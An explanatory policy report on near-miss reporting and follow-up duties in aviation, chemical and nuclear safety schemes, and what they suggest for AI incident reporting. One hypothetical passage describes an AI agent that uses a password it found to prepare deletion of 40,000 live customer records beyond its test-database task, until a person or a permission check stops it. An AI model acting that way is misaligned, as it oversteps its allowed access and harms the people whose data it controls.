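# Near-miss reporting and mandatory follow-up in AI incident reporting schemes

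## What is a near miss, and what counts as following one up?

Near-miss reporting means collecting accounts of events that could have caused harm but did not, so that people can find and remove the causes before something worse happens. Aviation, railways, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and hospitals have done this for decades, and governments, companies and researchers are now building similar schemes for artificial intelligence (AI). They have to decide which events people should report and what anyone must do once a report arrives. The older industries have answered these questions in different ways.

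### One error, several outcomes

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. A non-fatal event is one in which nobody died, so the term covers near misses as well as events that caused injuries or damage. "Incident" is the general word for a reportable event, and each law or scheme defines it differently. "Accident" usually implies serious harm, though the threshold varies between rulebooks. For US civil aviation, *§ 830.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines an accident as an event involving a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". Wingtip damage does not count as substantial, so a collision that crushes only a wingtip and injures nobody is legally an incident, but it is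 not a near miss because it caused harm.

Two events on American runways in 2023 show that the label an event receives depends little on the error itself. On 27 February a controller in Boston told the crew of a Learjet to line up on a runway and wait. The crew read the instruction back and then took off. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the captain explained that "in his mind, they were cleared for takeoff". A JetBlue flight with clearance to land on the crossing runway was about 30 feet above the ground when the Learjet passed in front of it. Surface-detection equipment had sounded an alert, the controller told the JetBlue crew to abandon the landing, and both aircraft flew on undamaged. The NTSB classified the event as an incident.

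Eight months later the crew of a Hawker business jet in Houston made the same mistake. They too were told to line up and wait, read the instruction back correctly, but then took off. The controller twice told them to stop and got no reply. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the Hawker's left wingtip struck the tail cone of a Cessna Citation that had just landed on the crossing runway. None of the seven people aboard the two aircraft was injured, but the Citation had substantial damage. The collision was therefore legally a non-fatal accident, not a near miss. A small difference in timing could have put the wing through the Citation's cabin, or let the two aircraft pass without touching. The same error on an otherwise empty airfield would have had no immediate consequence.

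The *Runway Incursions* page of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, gives a severity scale for these events. The scale runs from category D, an incorrect presence on the runway with no immediate safety consequences, up to category A, a narrowly avoided collision, and then to accident. Which of these count as near misses is a matter of judgment. Category A plainly qualifies, but a category D event on an empty runway qualifies only if the arrival of a second aircraft would be a slight change of circumstances.

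The grade also depends a good deal on luck. *Re-Evaluating* (Werfelman, 2016) describes a study in which FAA and Dutch researchers compared four cases of aircraft lining up without clearance. Assessors had graded them A, C or D, depending on whether a landing aircraft happened to be close. In one of the D cases, the pilot had also begun to take off without clearance, which the researchers thought was arguably the riskiest behaviour of the set. Categories A and B made up 1.2% of the incursions in their data, and the researchers worried that safety managers overreact to these and undervalue the lessons in the other 98.8%.

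### Four choices in every reporting scheme

Whoever sets up a scheme has to decide whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, whether reports are confidential or public, whether reporters get a safe harbour, and whether a regulator or a body without enforcement power runs it.

An industry can combine voluntary and mandatory reporting. The textbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes how Scotland's railways did this. Companies had to report every accident to a unit of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, while staff could report lesser events to CIRAS, a separate confidential scheme. This division makes practical sense because inspectors can discover unreported accidents from the wreckage and casualties, but often only the people involved know about a near miss.

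An anonymous report has no known sender. In a confidential scheme, the recipient knows who sent the report but removes the sender's identity before sharing it, and in an open scheme the name stays attached. Anonymity protects the reporter best but makes follow-up hardest, because nobody can contact the reporter with questions and asking around in the workplace may reveal who they are. As a compromise, CIRAS investigators interviewed the reporter in person or by telephone, though not by calling the workplace. They returned the original form without keeping a copy and removed identifying details before further analysis. Managers received anonymised reports every three months, which was enough to notice a pattern, but the reports probably contained too little detail and arrived too late for a manager to investigate a particular event.

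A safe harbour is a promise that a reporter will escape some penalty, or that nobody will use the report against its sender, if stated conditions are met. Its value depends on who makes the promise. FAA officials, whom *Motivations for Incident Reporting* quotes at length, named four things that stop people from sharing safety information: punishment by employers or regulators, public access to the reports, criminal prosecution and civil lawsuits. The agency could do something about its own penalties, and in 1998 it announced that it would not ordinarily use flight data from airlines' monitoring programmes for enforcement. Lawsuits were another matter. The officials considered them probably the most significant obstacle in the United States and saw little prospect that Congress would remove it. (Congress has gone further for the investigators' own work: litigants may not use an NTSB accident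 report as evidence in a civil claim for damages.)

The last choice is whether the body that receives reports should have enforcement power. A regulator can order changes, but people who fear its penalties have a reason not to report. A body without enforcement power can compel less, but it can better reassure people who report. For this reassurance, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA runs, and its British counterpart CHIRP are both separate from the regulator.

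### Follow-up as a sequence of steps

Follow-up is whatever people do after a report arrives. It has six steps, and a duty to follow up may cover one of them or all six. The duty may fall on the organisation where the event happened, the recipient of the report, or an independent body that neither built nor operated the system.

| Step | What it involves | Who could owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Confirming receipt and telling the reporter what happens next | The recipient |
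| Triage | Deciding how much attention the report should get | The recipient, or the reporter's organisation if it screens reports first |
| Investigate | Looking for the technical and organisational conditions that made the event possible | The reporter's organisation, the recipient or an independent body |
| Correct | Changing a design, procedure or practice so that the same kind of event does not recur | The reporter's organisation or its supplier, under orders if the recipient is a regulator |
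| Verify | Checking that the change happened and that it worked | The recipient or an independent body; the organisation itself, with less credibility |
| Share | Passing the lesson to others who run similar systems | The recipient or an independent body |

Triage is unavoidable because there are too many incidents to investigate each one in depth. The United States recorded more than 1,600 runway incursions in 2025, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. An older estimate in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* is that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) spent about $3 million a year on roughly 30,000 reports, or about $100 per report. That is enough to pay someone to read and classify a report, but not to pay for a root-cause analysis, which is a structured inquiry into the conditions that made an event possible.

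The researchers in Werfelman's article proposed sorting incursions by risk rather than by outcome, where most people would start. They would estimate the likelihood of a collision using only what was known when the incursion began. They drew up 169 main scenarios and could match 98.7% of a sample of 232 real incursions to at least one of them. Their method takes much more work than measuring the closest distance between two aircraft, because every scenario needs a collision model.

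Correction often stops at advice to be careful. One pilot told the ASRS about landing with the wheels up because a noise-cancelling headset had masked the warning horn, and recommended taking one earpiece off before landing. This may help that pilot, but it doesn't change the headset. In Britain, a contributor to CHIRP complained that flying with one ear uncovered was itself a significant risk. Verification would have exposed the conflict before anyone passed on either lesson. Another CHIRP contributor had entered a longitude as west instead of east. The editors suggested that a second pilot confirm such entries, but this check had been part of standard crew training for almost twenty years, and errors of this type had continued.

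Sharing reports also requires cooperation from industry. A European network for exchanging confidential aviation reports ran from 1992 until 1999, when it closed because parts of the industry would not support it.

### Why the boundary is harder to draw for AI

Near misses on a runway can be measured by distance. In the study that Werfelman described, most category A incursions came within 60 metres horizontally and 40 metres vertically. AI has no comparable measure and no agreed definition of a near miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list the boundary between incidents and near misses as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and they found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but only for the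 purposes of that paper, because there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

Two definitions have most influenced public records of AI incidents. The first comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and researchers fill from news stories and other published documents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The second comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation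 of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these outcomes is an AI hazard. Hazards include both near misses and AI-related risks in general, so a count of hazards mixes harms that nearly happened with harms that might happen some day.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A company asks an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to remove duplicates from a test copy of its customer database. The agent finds a password for the live database and prepares a command that would delete 40,000 real records. In one version, an engineer from another team happens to glance at the screen and kills the process. In another, nobody is watching, but an automatic permission check, which the company installed to stop such commands, blocks it.

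Under the OECD's definition, both versions are hazards and neither is an incident. The database's editors would probably separate them. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something external to the system and independent of it prevented the outcome, and an event stopped by a built-in safeguard working as designed does not usually count. They contrast a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power with one that detects its abnormal movement and shuts itself down. So the engineer's version goes into the database as an incident and the permission check's version most likely stays out, although the agent did the same thing in both.

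The rule exists because developers constantly run automatic filters over AI inputs and outputs, and if every blocked action counted as a near miss, the volume would make the reports worthless. But the rule depends on where the system ends, and Atherton and McGregor allow that an AI system can include human operators and workflows. If the company pays the engineer to review the agent's commands, one can argue that the review is either an external intervention or a safeguard working as designed. Boston is also doubtful as a near miss on this test, because the alert and the controller did what the airport had put them there to do, though few people in aviation would call that night uneventful. Published evidence is also often too thin to decide. When annotators classified 100 early entries in the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

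Even a clearly worded definition can be hard to apply. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI events deserve international attention and tests them on ten cases. Harm may occur where the developer cannot see it. A company may know that its model helped someone with a weapon, or that a thief copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but have no way to find out what happened next. It then cannot tell a near miss from the start of a disaster. Small harms also accumulate. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced some 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each perhaps a 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and together a 4 or 5. Psychological harm from long use of a chatbot may involve no single event that anyone could report. The near-miss criterion did cover an exposed database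 on a platform for AI agents, where the potential harm was much larger than the actual harm. But an alleged ricin plot, which the researchers had labelled a near miss, met none of the eight criteria.

The definitions affect follow-up. The European Union's AI Act requires reports only when harm has occurred, and the laws in California and New York mostly do the same. The OECD's later reporting framework, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), also covers hazards but expressly offers no guidelines on preventive or corrective action after an event. The OECD's public monitor tracks both incidents and hazards, but it draws them from news coverage (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*), so a near miss that a company keeps to itself will not appear there.

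### Does the search for causes depend on the outcome?

The claim to be tested is that people search less for the causes of events in which no one dies, and that follow-up should therefore be mandatory rather than discretionary.

Boston and Houston partly illustrate this. The NTSB sent nobody to Boston and published a nine-page report, whereas it sent six people to Houston, according to FlightGlobal, and published 27 pages. The Houston investigators compared the pilots' memories with the tower recordings and found that both men remembered a takeoff clearance that the controller had never given. They attributed this to expectation bias, the tendency to hear what one expects to hear, and to distraction by speed readings that had disappeared from the cockpit displays. They also found that the cockpit voice recorder had not been working. The Boston captain had described much the same false belief,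 but the report on that event does not explain how the crew came to hold it.

But nobody died in Houston either, so the contrast is between a near miss and a non-fatal event that caused damage. Much of that contrast may come from the law, because Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident. Two cases cannot show how people behave when they are free to choose whether to investigate. Even if people do investigate less thoroughly when nobody has died, it does not follow that they should be required to do more. A duty to investigate would be justified only if the causes they overlook are worth finding and the duty leads to real inquiries rather than paperwork or fewer reports.

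## How does confidential near-miss reporting work in aviation?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same error at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline investigated and warned its own pilots, but no other airline heard about the incident.

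### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying from Ohio to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds there forced it to divert to Dulles. It was 44 nautical miles from Dulles and flying on instruments when the controller cleared the crew for the approach to runway 12 without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the figure on the approach chart's side view. The chart's overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch of the route. The captain noticed this during the descent but decided it did not apply. The aircraft hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

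According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), pilots and controllers had different ideas about who was keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. The crew believed a controller would not clear them until nothing was in the way, while the controller expected them to follow the chart. About half an hour earlier, another crew had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude, and landed safely.

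The October crew had not asked, and they went down to 1,800 feet about 25 miles from the airport's radio beacon. They landed without trouble and understood what they had done only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. The NTSB did not name their airline, but a NASA paper, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, identifies it as United. The crew reported the approach through an internal programme United had started that January, which let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them.

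United followed up by contacting the Dulles tower. Its representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. The company also asked several of its pilots about the chart, and all of them read it correctly. This was a weak test, because pilots who are asked about a chart on the ground probably read it more carefully than a crew preparing to land. United concluded that it did not need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own. The understanding with the tower did not hold, since Flight 514 got its clearance at 44 miles.

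NASA's anniversary account of ASRS, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), attributes the failure to the lack of any system for passing such warnings between airlines. The NTSB also found that the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding, but the board did not accept this and listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing cause. A shared report could have saved Flight 514 by reaching its captain, but it is less clear that one more report would have led the FAA to act.

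The crash led the FAA to tell controllers to include altitude restrictions in such clearances, require airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching ground, and have the radar system modified to alert controllers when an aircraft strayed from its altitude, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. When the same error had earlier hurt nobody, United had responded with a notice to its own pilots. A duty to investigate near misses would aim to prompt wider changes before a crash, though this is a single case and United had far less power to change the system than the FAA did.

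The NTSB regretted that the October event had not been open to "uninhibited reporting and subsequent investigation". ASRS was built to supply the reporting.

### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA responded in the spring of 1975 with its own reporting programme, which offered a limited waiver of penalties. But William Reynard, writing in the 1990s as director of ASRS, recalled in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about sending sensitive reports to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

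NASA could not fine anyone or suspend a licence, and its researchers wanted the data for their work on human error. The FAA still pays for most of the system and grants the waiver, but it learns who sent a report only in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA also bars the system's analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA states in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) that confidentiality has not been breached under NASA's management.

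Reynard distinguished two protections that people often confuse. "Use immunity" bars the FAA from using the report against anyone. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA waives the penalty for the violation, even if it learned of the violation another way. Reynard thought that a scheme could conceivably start without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. In 1979 the FAA wrote use immunity into regulation and narrowed transactional immunity. This was contentious, but Reynard reported general agreement that the original, broader waiver would eventually have failed and caused the reporting system to fail too.

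### One report from start to finish

If the captain of the Learjet that took off without clearance in Boston had decided to file a report with ASRS, he would have filled in a form online or on paper and described what happened in his own words. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators all use ASRS, and anyone else can file a report too.

To qualify for the waiver, he would have to send the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day he knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years. If he met these conditions, the FAA could still record a violation but would impose no fine or suspension. The waiver would matter in Boston because the FAA had its own evidence from the tower.

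The two protections have different limits under the FAA's policy:

| What the report describes | Does NASA withhold the name? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation, reported within ten days by someone with a clean five-year record | Yes | Yes |
| The same violation, reported late | Yes | No |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No |
| An event that reveals a lack of competence or qualification | Yes | No |
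| An accident | No; the NTSB and the FAA receive the report with the name | No |
| A crime | No; the Department of Justice and the FAA receive it with the name | No |

The Houston crew would have fallen into the fifth row, because their collision was legally an accident. The protection therefore depends partly on luck. Accidents are excluded because the NTSB has to investigate them, and it could hardly do so if another federal agency kept the witnesses' identities secret. As a result, ASRS covers near misses and minor harm, but not events that the law requires to be investigated.

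Two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much attention it should get, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which gives data to the end of 2023. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports of the same event into one record, which might include both the Learjet captain's account and one from the JetBlue crew. Every report gets a broad classification, but only those the analysts select go on to detailed coding and the public database.

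An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something, but only before NASA returns the strip that carries the reporter's name and telephone number. NASA stamps the strip with the date, so it serves as the reporter's proof of filing on time. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, removes identifying details from the text and destroys the original report. After that, not even NASA can ask the reporter a new question. Removing identifying details may also remove useful ones. In AVweb's *NASA Forms*, a pilot who had browsed recent entries complained that one about an "unusual reading" on an oxygen gauge was vague, and blamed the anonymity.

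If the report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, the analysts send an alert without names to the organisation responsible. Alerts often concern ordinary problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked a piece of pavement closed to aircraft. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and set a date for the correction. After a third, about taxiing instructions, Charlotte airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong directions and began working with its controllers on accuracy. In each case NASA passed on the report, and the recipient looked into the problem and proposed a remedy.

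Anyone can search the database and learn from the reports. NASA has also published a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, since 1979. It reprints extracts from reports as lessons for other crews, much as United's notice did for its own pilots, and now gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it started and 106,087 in 2023. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a safety foundation for charter operators, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports in total by April 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, and air traffic controllers sent 3%.

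Few reports lead to an alert. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that NASA issued 130 alert bulletins from 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation, or about one for every 11. In February 2026 there were 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Many reports today may describe familiar problems, or come from pilots who mainly want the waiver, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the analysts have become less attentive. But a person who files now should expect NASA to classify the report and return the strip, and only rarely to ask somebody to fix something.

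### What ASRS does not do

ASRS does not verify reports. Analysts can ask the reporter for more detail, but according to Reynard, their mandate forbids them to check the story with anyone else, and the system lacked the resources to investigate anyway. The ban protects confidentiality but leaves errors in the record. The FAA warns database users that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders show, and that some reporters may play down their own part.

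ASRS cannot order a correction either. Linda Connell, of the NASA centre that runs it, explained in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system "does not monitor or demand corrective action" and deliberately stays out of that process, because people might stop reporting if they saw NASA taking sides over who should fix what. In the policy that governs the programme, the FAA undertakes to correct defects "as necessary", but the FAA decides what is necessary and the policy has no force of law. In that first quarter of 1976, recipients answered 108 of the 130 bulletins and were acting on 70. That is a respectable result for a system that cannot compel anyone, but the other 60 bulletins had no action recorded.

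No one can calculate from ASRS how often a type of event happens, because reporting is voluntary and people's willingness to report varies with their job, their fear of a penalty and how serious the event seemed. Intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop cannot be used to judge whether each flight became safer. The New York Times, in a passage that appears in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade but could not tell whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased. Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, held that its value lay in careful study of the narratives and not in counting events. Becky Hooey repeated this view as director of ASRS in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021). Researchers have used the narratives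 in this way to study how organisations learn.

### A committee that does investigate

Many American airlines and repair companies also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to their own company. The program started as a trial for one airline's pilots, and the FAA first published guidance on it in 1997. The company, the FAA, and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints a member to an event review committee.

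Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee must investigate the events that employees report, with interviews where appropriate, and propose solutions. Once a year it must also check whether earlier corrections worked and whether someone has since undone them, for example by rewriting a manual or checklist. ASRS has no equivalent check. One would have helped United in 1974, when nobody checked its understanding with the Dulles tower.

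The committee decides by consensus, which means each member must find a decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. If the members cannot agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether the programme will accept it. The FAA takes no enforcement action against an employee whose report is accepted. The grounds for excluding a report include crimes, drug and alcohol offences and intentional falsification. Since 2020 the FAA's member has been allowed to skip meetings on reports that raise no question of violations, recklessness or fitness to fly, and reads the minutes instead.

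The committee has more power over the employee than over the company. If it tells a pilot to retrain and the pilot does not finish, it excludes the report from the programme and the FAA can investigate. If it recommends that the company change a procedure, the company may accept, alter or refuse the change, and the programme only records the reason for a refusal. Root causes often lie in procedures, equipment and schedules, so the committee has less power where a correction might do the most good.

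A national body could not easily work this way either, because it would receive too many reports. The 292 companies in the charter foundation's programme filed 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025, an average of fewer than four each, which is few enough for a committee to discuss properly. NASA was receiving more than eight reports every hour of the working day.

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes further weaknesses in company schemes. Fear of liability can distort an internal inquiry, managers may be tempted to suppress embarrassing findings, and the lesson stays inside the company unless somebody passes it on. United's programme in 1974 had this last weakness. Most airlines with an ASAP now support sharing their reports with ASRS, so an event can be investigated by the company and also recorded in the national database.

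ASRS is the best-known model for people designing AI reporting schemes, and it obtains candid reports by promising confidentiality. Its founders deliberately left out investigation because they judged that checking stories and pressing for corrections would lose them the reporters' trust. A developer or government that copies ASRS alone should expect honest accounts of near misses, but nobody will be obliged to find out why they happened. ASAP shows that a scheme can both protect reporters and investigate their reports, provided that investigators can still reach the reporter and the company lets a regulator and a union take part. However, companies join ASAP voluntarily. European and international rules do require analysis or investigation of some aviation events that hurt nobody, but those duties come from laws separate from the confidential reporting schemes.

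## Which industries must investigate an event in which nobody was hurt?

Aviation, the chemical industry and nuclear power all have rules that require someone to investigate certain events in which nobody was hurt. Under international aviation rules, governments must investigate. European aviation law also requires companies to do so, and the US chemical and nuclear rules require it of whoever runs the plant. England's National Health Service (NHS) has moved away from mandatory investigation, and since 2022 has let hospitals decide for themselves how to respond to most events.

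### Serious incidents in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". A note adds that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". The country where a serious incident happens must open an investigation if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kg (about 5,000 lb). For lighter aircraft, *Annex 13* only recommends an investigation, though it requires one after an accident whatever the aircraft weighs.

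ICAO adopted Annex 13, its standards for aircraft accident investigation, in 1951. It added serious incidents to the annex in 1994 but began requiring investigations of those involving heavier aircraft only in 2010.

The probability of an accident is hard to judge afterwards, so guidance from 2019 splits the judgment into two questions. Investigators first ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident. They then ask what defences remained between the event and that accident, counting only those that worked or were still in reserve. If several defences would have had to fail by coincidence, the event is an ordinary incident. If few or none were left, or only luck prevented the accident, it is a serious incident. Hong Kong's investigation authority, the AAIA, applies the same test in almost the same words.

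The Learjet's takeoff in Boston would very probably count as serious. A collision was plainly credible, and little else would have prevented it if the alert and the controller had failed. ICAO's examples of serious incidents include near collisions that require an avoidance manoeuvre. An event can therefore count as serious even if two aircraft on converging paths miss each other by luck, but the classification still depends on whether a second aircraft happened to be there.

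It also avoids the problem with the AI Incident Database's rule on built-in safeguards, because under ICAO's guidance it doesn't matter whose safeguard it was. In the example of the AI agent that tried to delete customer records, an investigator using this approach would consider what would have happened if the permission check had failed too. The event would look minor if there was a recent backup, but serious if there wasn't, even though the check worked.

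Each country must give these investigations to an authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Their only purpose is prevention, and they run separately from any proceedings over blame. The authority must start investigating immediately and publish its final report within twelve months if possible. If it can't, it must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the event. But the authority decides how thorough an investigation should be based on the lessons it expects to draw, so it can lawfully do a minimal investigation of a near miss if it doesn't expect to learn much.

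The requirements for correction are weaker still. A government that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to tell the investigating country what it is doing, or why it will do nothing. It must also monitor the progress of any action it takes, a duty ICAO made binding in 2018, but nobody has to show that the action worked.

ICAO can't force a government to finish an investigation either. In March 2026 it acknowledged that countries had ended some accident investigations early, or handed them over entirely to other organisations, so that final reports came late or never. This happened even though accidents attract far more attention than near misses. ICAO's concern arose from recent accidents with suspected unlawful interference, where a government may have reasons not to find out what happened. It adopted an amendment, applicable from November 2028, suggesting that a country with a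 conflict of interest delegate the investigation or invite outside observers.

### Company duties in European aviation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* covers far more events than Annex 13. It defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Captains, engineers, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and certain others must report listed types of occurrence that may pose a significant risk. They must report within 72 hours, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to pass the details to the authorities. Every organisation must also have a system for voluntary reports of anything not on the mandatory list.

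The follow-up is closer to the full six steps than in most schemes. The organisation must analyse the reports it collects, singly or in groups, to find the hazards behind them and decide what to correct. It must make the correction in good time, monitor whether it works, and regularly tell its staff what resulted from their reports. If the analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, the organisation has 30 days from the original report to send the authority any preliminary results and planned action. Final results are due, in principle, within three months. If the authority finds the correction inadequate, it must ensure that the organisation takes further action.

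The duty to analyse applies to voluntary reports too. A mechanic can choose whether to report a confusing label on a fuel panel, but if the mechanic does, the company must analyse the report. Under ASRS, both reporting and follow-up are optional. European law shows that follow-up can be compulsory even when reporting is voluntary.

The main weakness is that the 30-day deadline applies only if the company finds a risk, so a company that looks briefly and finds none doesn't have to send anything. The authority may still ask for the analysis of any occurrence it knows about, but an official first has to suspect that the company missed something. Every stored report must also include a risk classification, which the authority reviews, so officials have at least one occasion to disagree.

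A review of the regulation, available on EU Monitor, a site that follows European legislation, found no evidence that companies generally miss the 30-day deadline. However, many in the industry told the reviewers that 30 days was too short for a preliminary analysis. Companies can exceed the three-month limit if they justify the delay.

The regulation protects people who must report their own mistakes. Staff who handle reports may share personal details only where an investigation absolutely needs them, and may never enter them in the national database. An investigator can therefore go back to the reporter with questions, which ASRS can no longer do once it has returned the identification strip. Employers may not penalise people for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can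 override this.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care. It also does not prevent private lawsuits, which national law governs.

Compulsory analysis also gives analysts reason to fear blame. An analyst who classes a report as low risk leaves a record of that decision, and after a crash the same report can look like an obvious warning. The regulation's preamble notes that people who re-analyse an event after an accident find risks they might otherwise have missed, and it urges governments not to prosecute officials for decisions that were reasonable given what they knew at the time. The passage mentions only officials at public authorities, so analysts at airlines do not get the same assurance. Anyone designing a duty to follow up near misses would have to address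 this fear, because a nervous analyst may classify everything as serious or write down as little as possible.

### Chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires employers with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals on site to investigate every incident that "resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in a catastrophic release" (29 CFR 1910.119(m)). They must start the investigation as promptly as possible and within 48 hours. The *Incident investigation* section of the Washington Administrative Code sets the same requirement for Washington State in almost identical words.

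An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, which protects people and the environment outside the site, has the same trigger and the same 48-hour deadline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident investigation* (1996), the team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. Its report must describe what happened, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The company must then promptly resolve the findings, document its corrections, review the report with the workers whose jobs it affects, and keep it for five years.

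Neither rule requires the company to send this report to the government. The company can keep it in its own files, and an inspector may or may not ask for it. Operators of other plants with the same equipment may never learn of the problem.

OSHA's rule leaves much of the decision to investigate to the employer, who also pays for the investigation. It has no counterpart to ICAO's two questions. Suppose a level alarm fails and a tank of flammable liquid is about to overflow when a passing worker notices and shuts the valve. The employer must investigate. If an automatic cut-off had stopped the flow instead, with a second one behind it, the employer could argue that a catastrophic release was never reasonably possible.

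Under the EPA's rule, the requirements for an investigation depend on the event's outcome. In the version in force in June 2026, the company must find root causes by a recognised method, and finish within twelve months, only if the event meets the test for inclusion in the company's accident history. Broadly, this means a release that killed or injured someone, did significant damage, or forced people to evacuate or shelter. An investigation of a near miss must list the contributing factors but has no deadline.

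The EPA extended root-cause analysis to near misses in January 2017 but withdrew the requirement in 2019. When it restored root-cause analysis in 2024, it did so only for accidents that had caused harm. An accident that hurt somebody can therefore receive a deeper investigation than a near miss with the same cause.

### Nuclear power

The operator of an American nuclear plant must act on faults before they cause anything an airline would call an incident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) quality rules for power reactors, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, require the operator to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", a term that includes failures, malfunctions, deficiencies and defective parts. If the condition is significant, the operator must also determine its cause, act to prevent a repeat, document both and report them to management. The rules set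 no fixed number of days for these steps. The operator must audit its quality programme, and NRC inspectors examine how well the operator finds and fixes problems.

This trigger is so broad that a typical plant receives thousands of reports a year, most of them about small matters. The workload stays manageable because the plant must correct every reported condition but has to investigate the cause only when the condition is significant.

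The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has also screened operators' reports since 1979 for events that could have led to core damage, in which reactor fuel overheats and begins to break down. For each candidate, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong.

An invented example shows the calculation. A storm cuts a reactor off from the grid, and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. The second one starts, and the plant stays cool until the grid returns. The analysts treat the first generator as failed, because it did fail. But they don't treat the second as certain to work just because it worked on the day. They give it its usual chance of failure, say 1 in 50. Core damage would also have required a steam-driven cooling pump to fail (1 in 20) and the crew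 to run out of time to restore power (1 in 25). If these failures are independent, the probability is:

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

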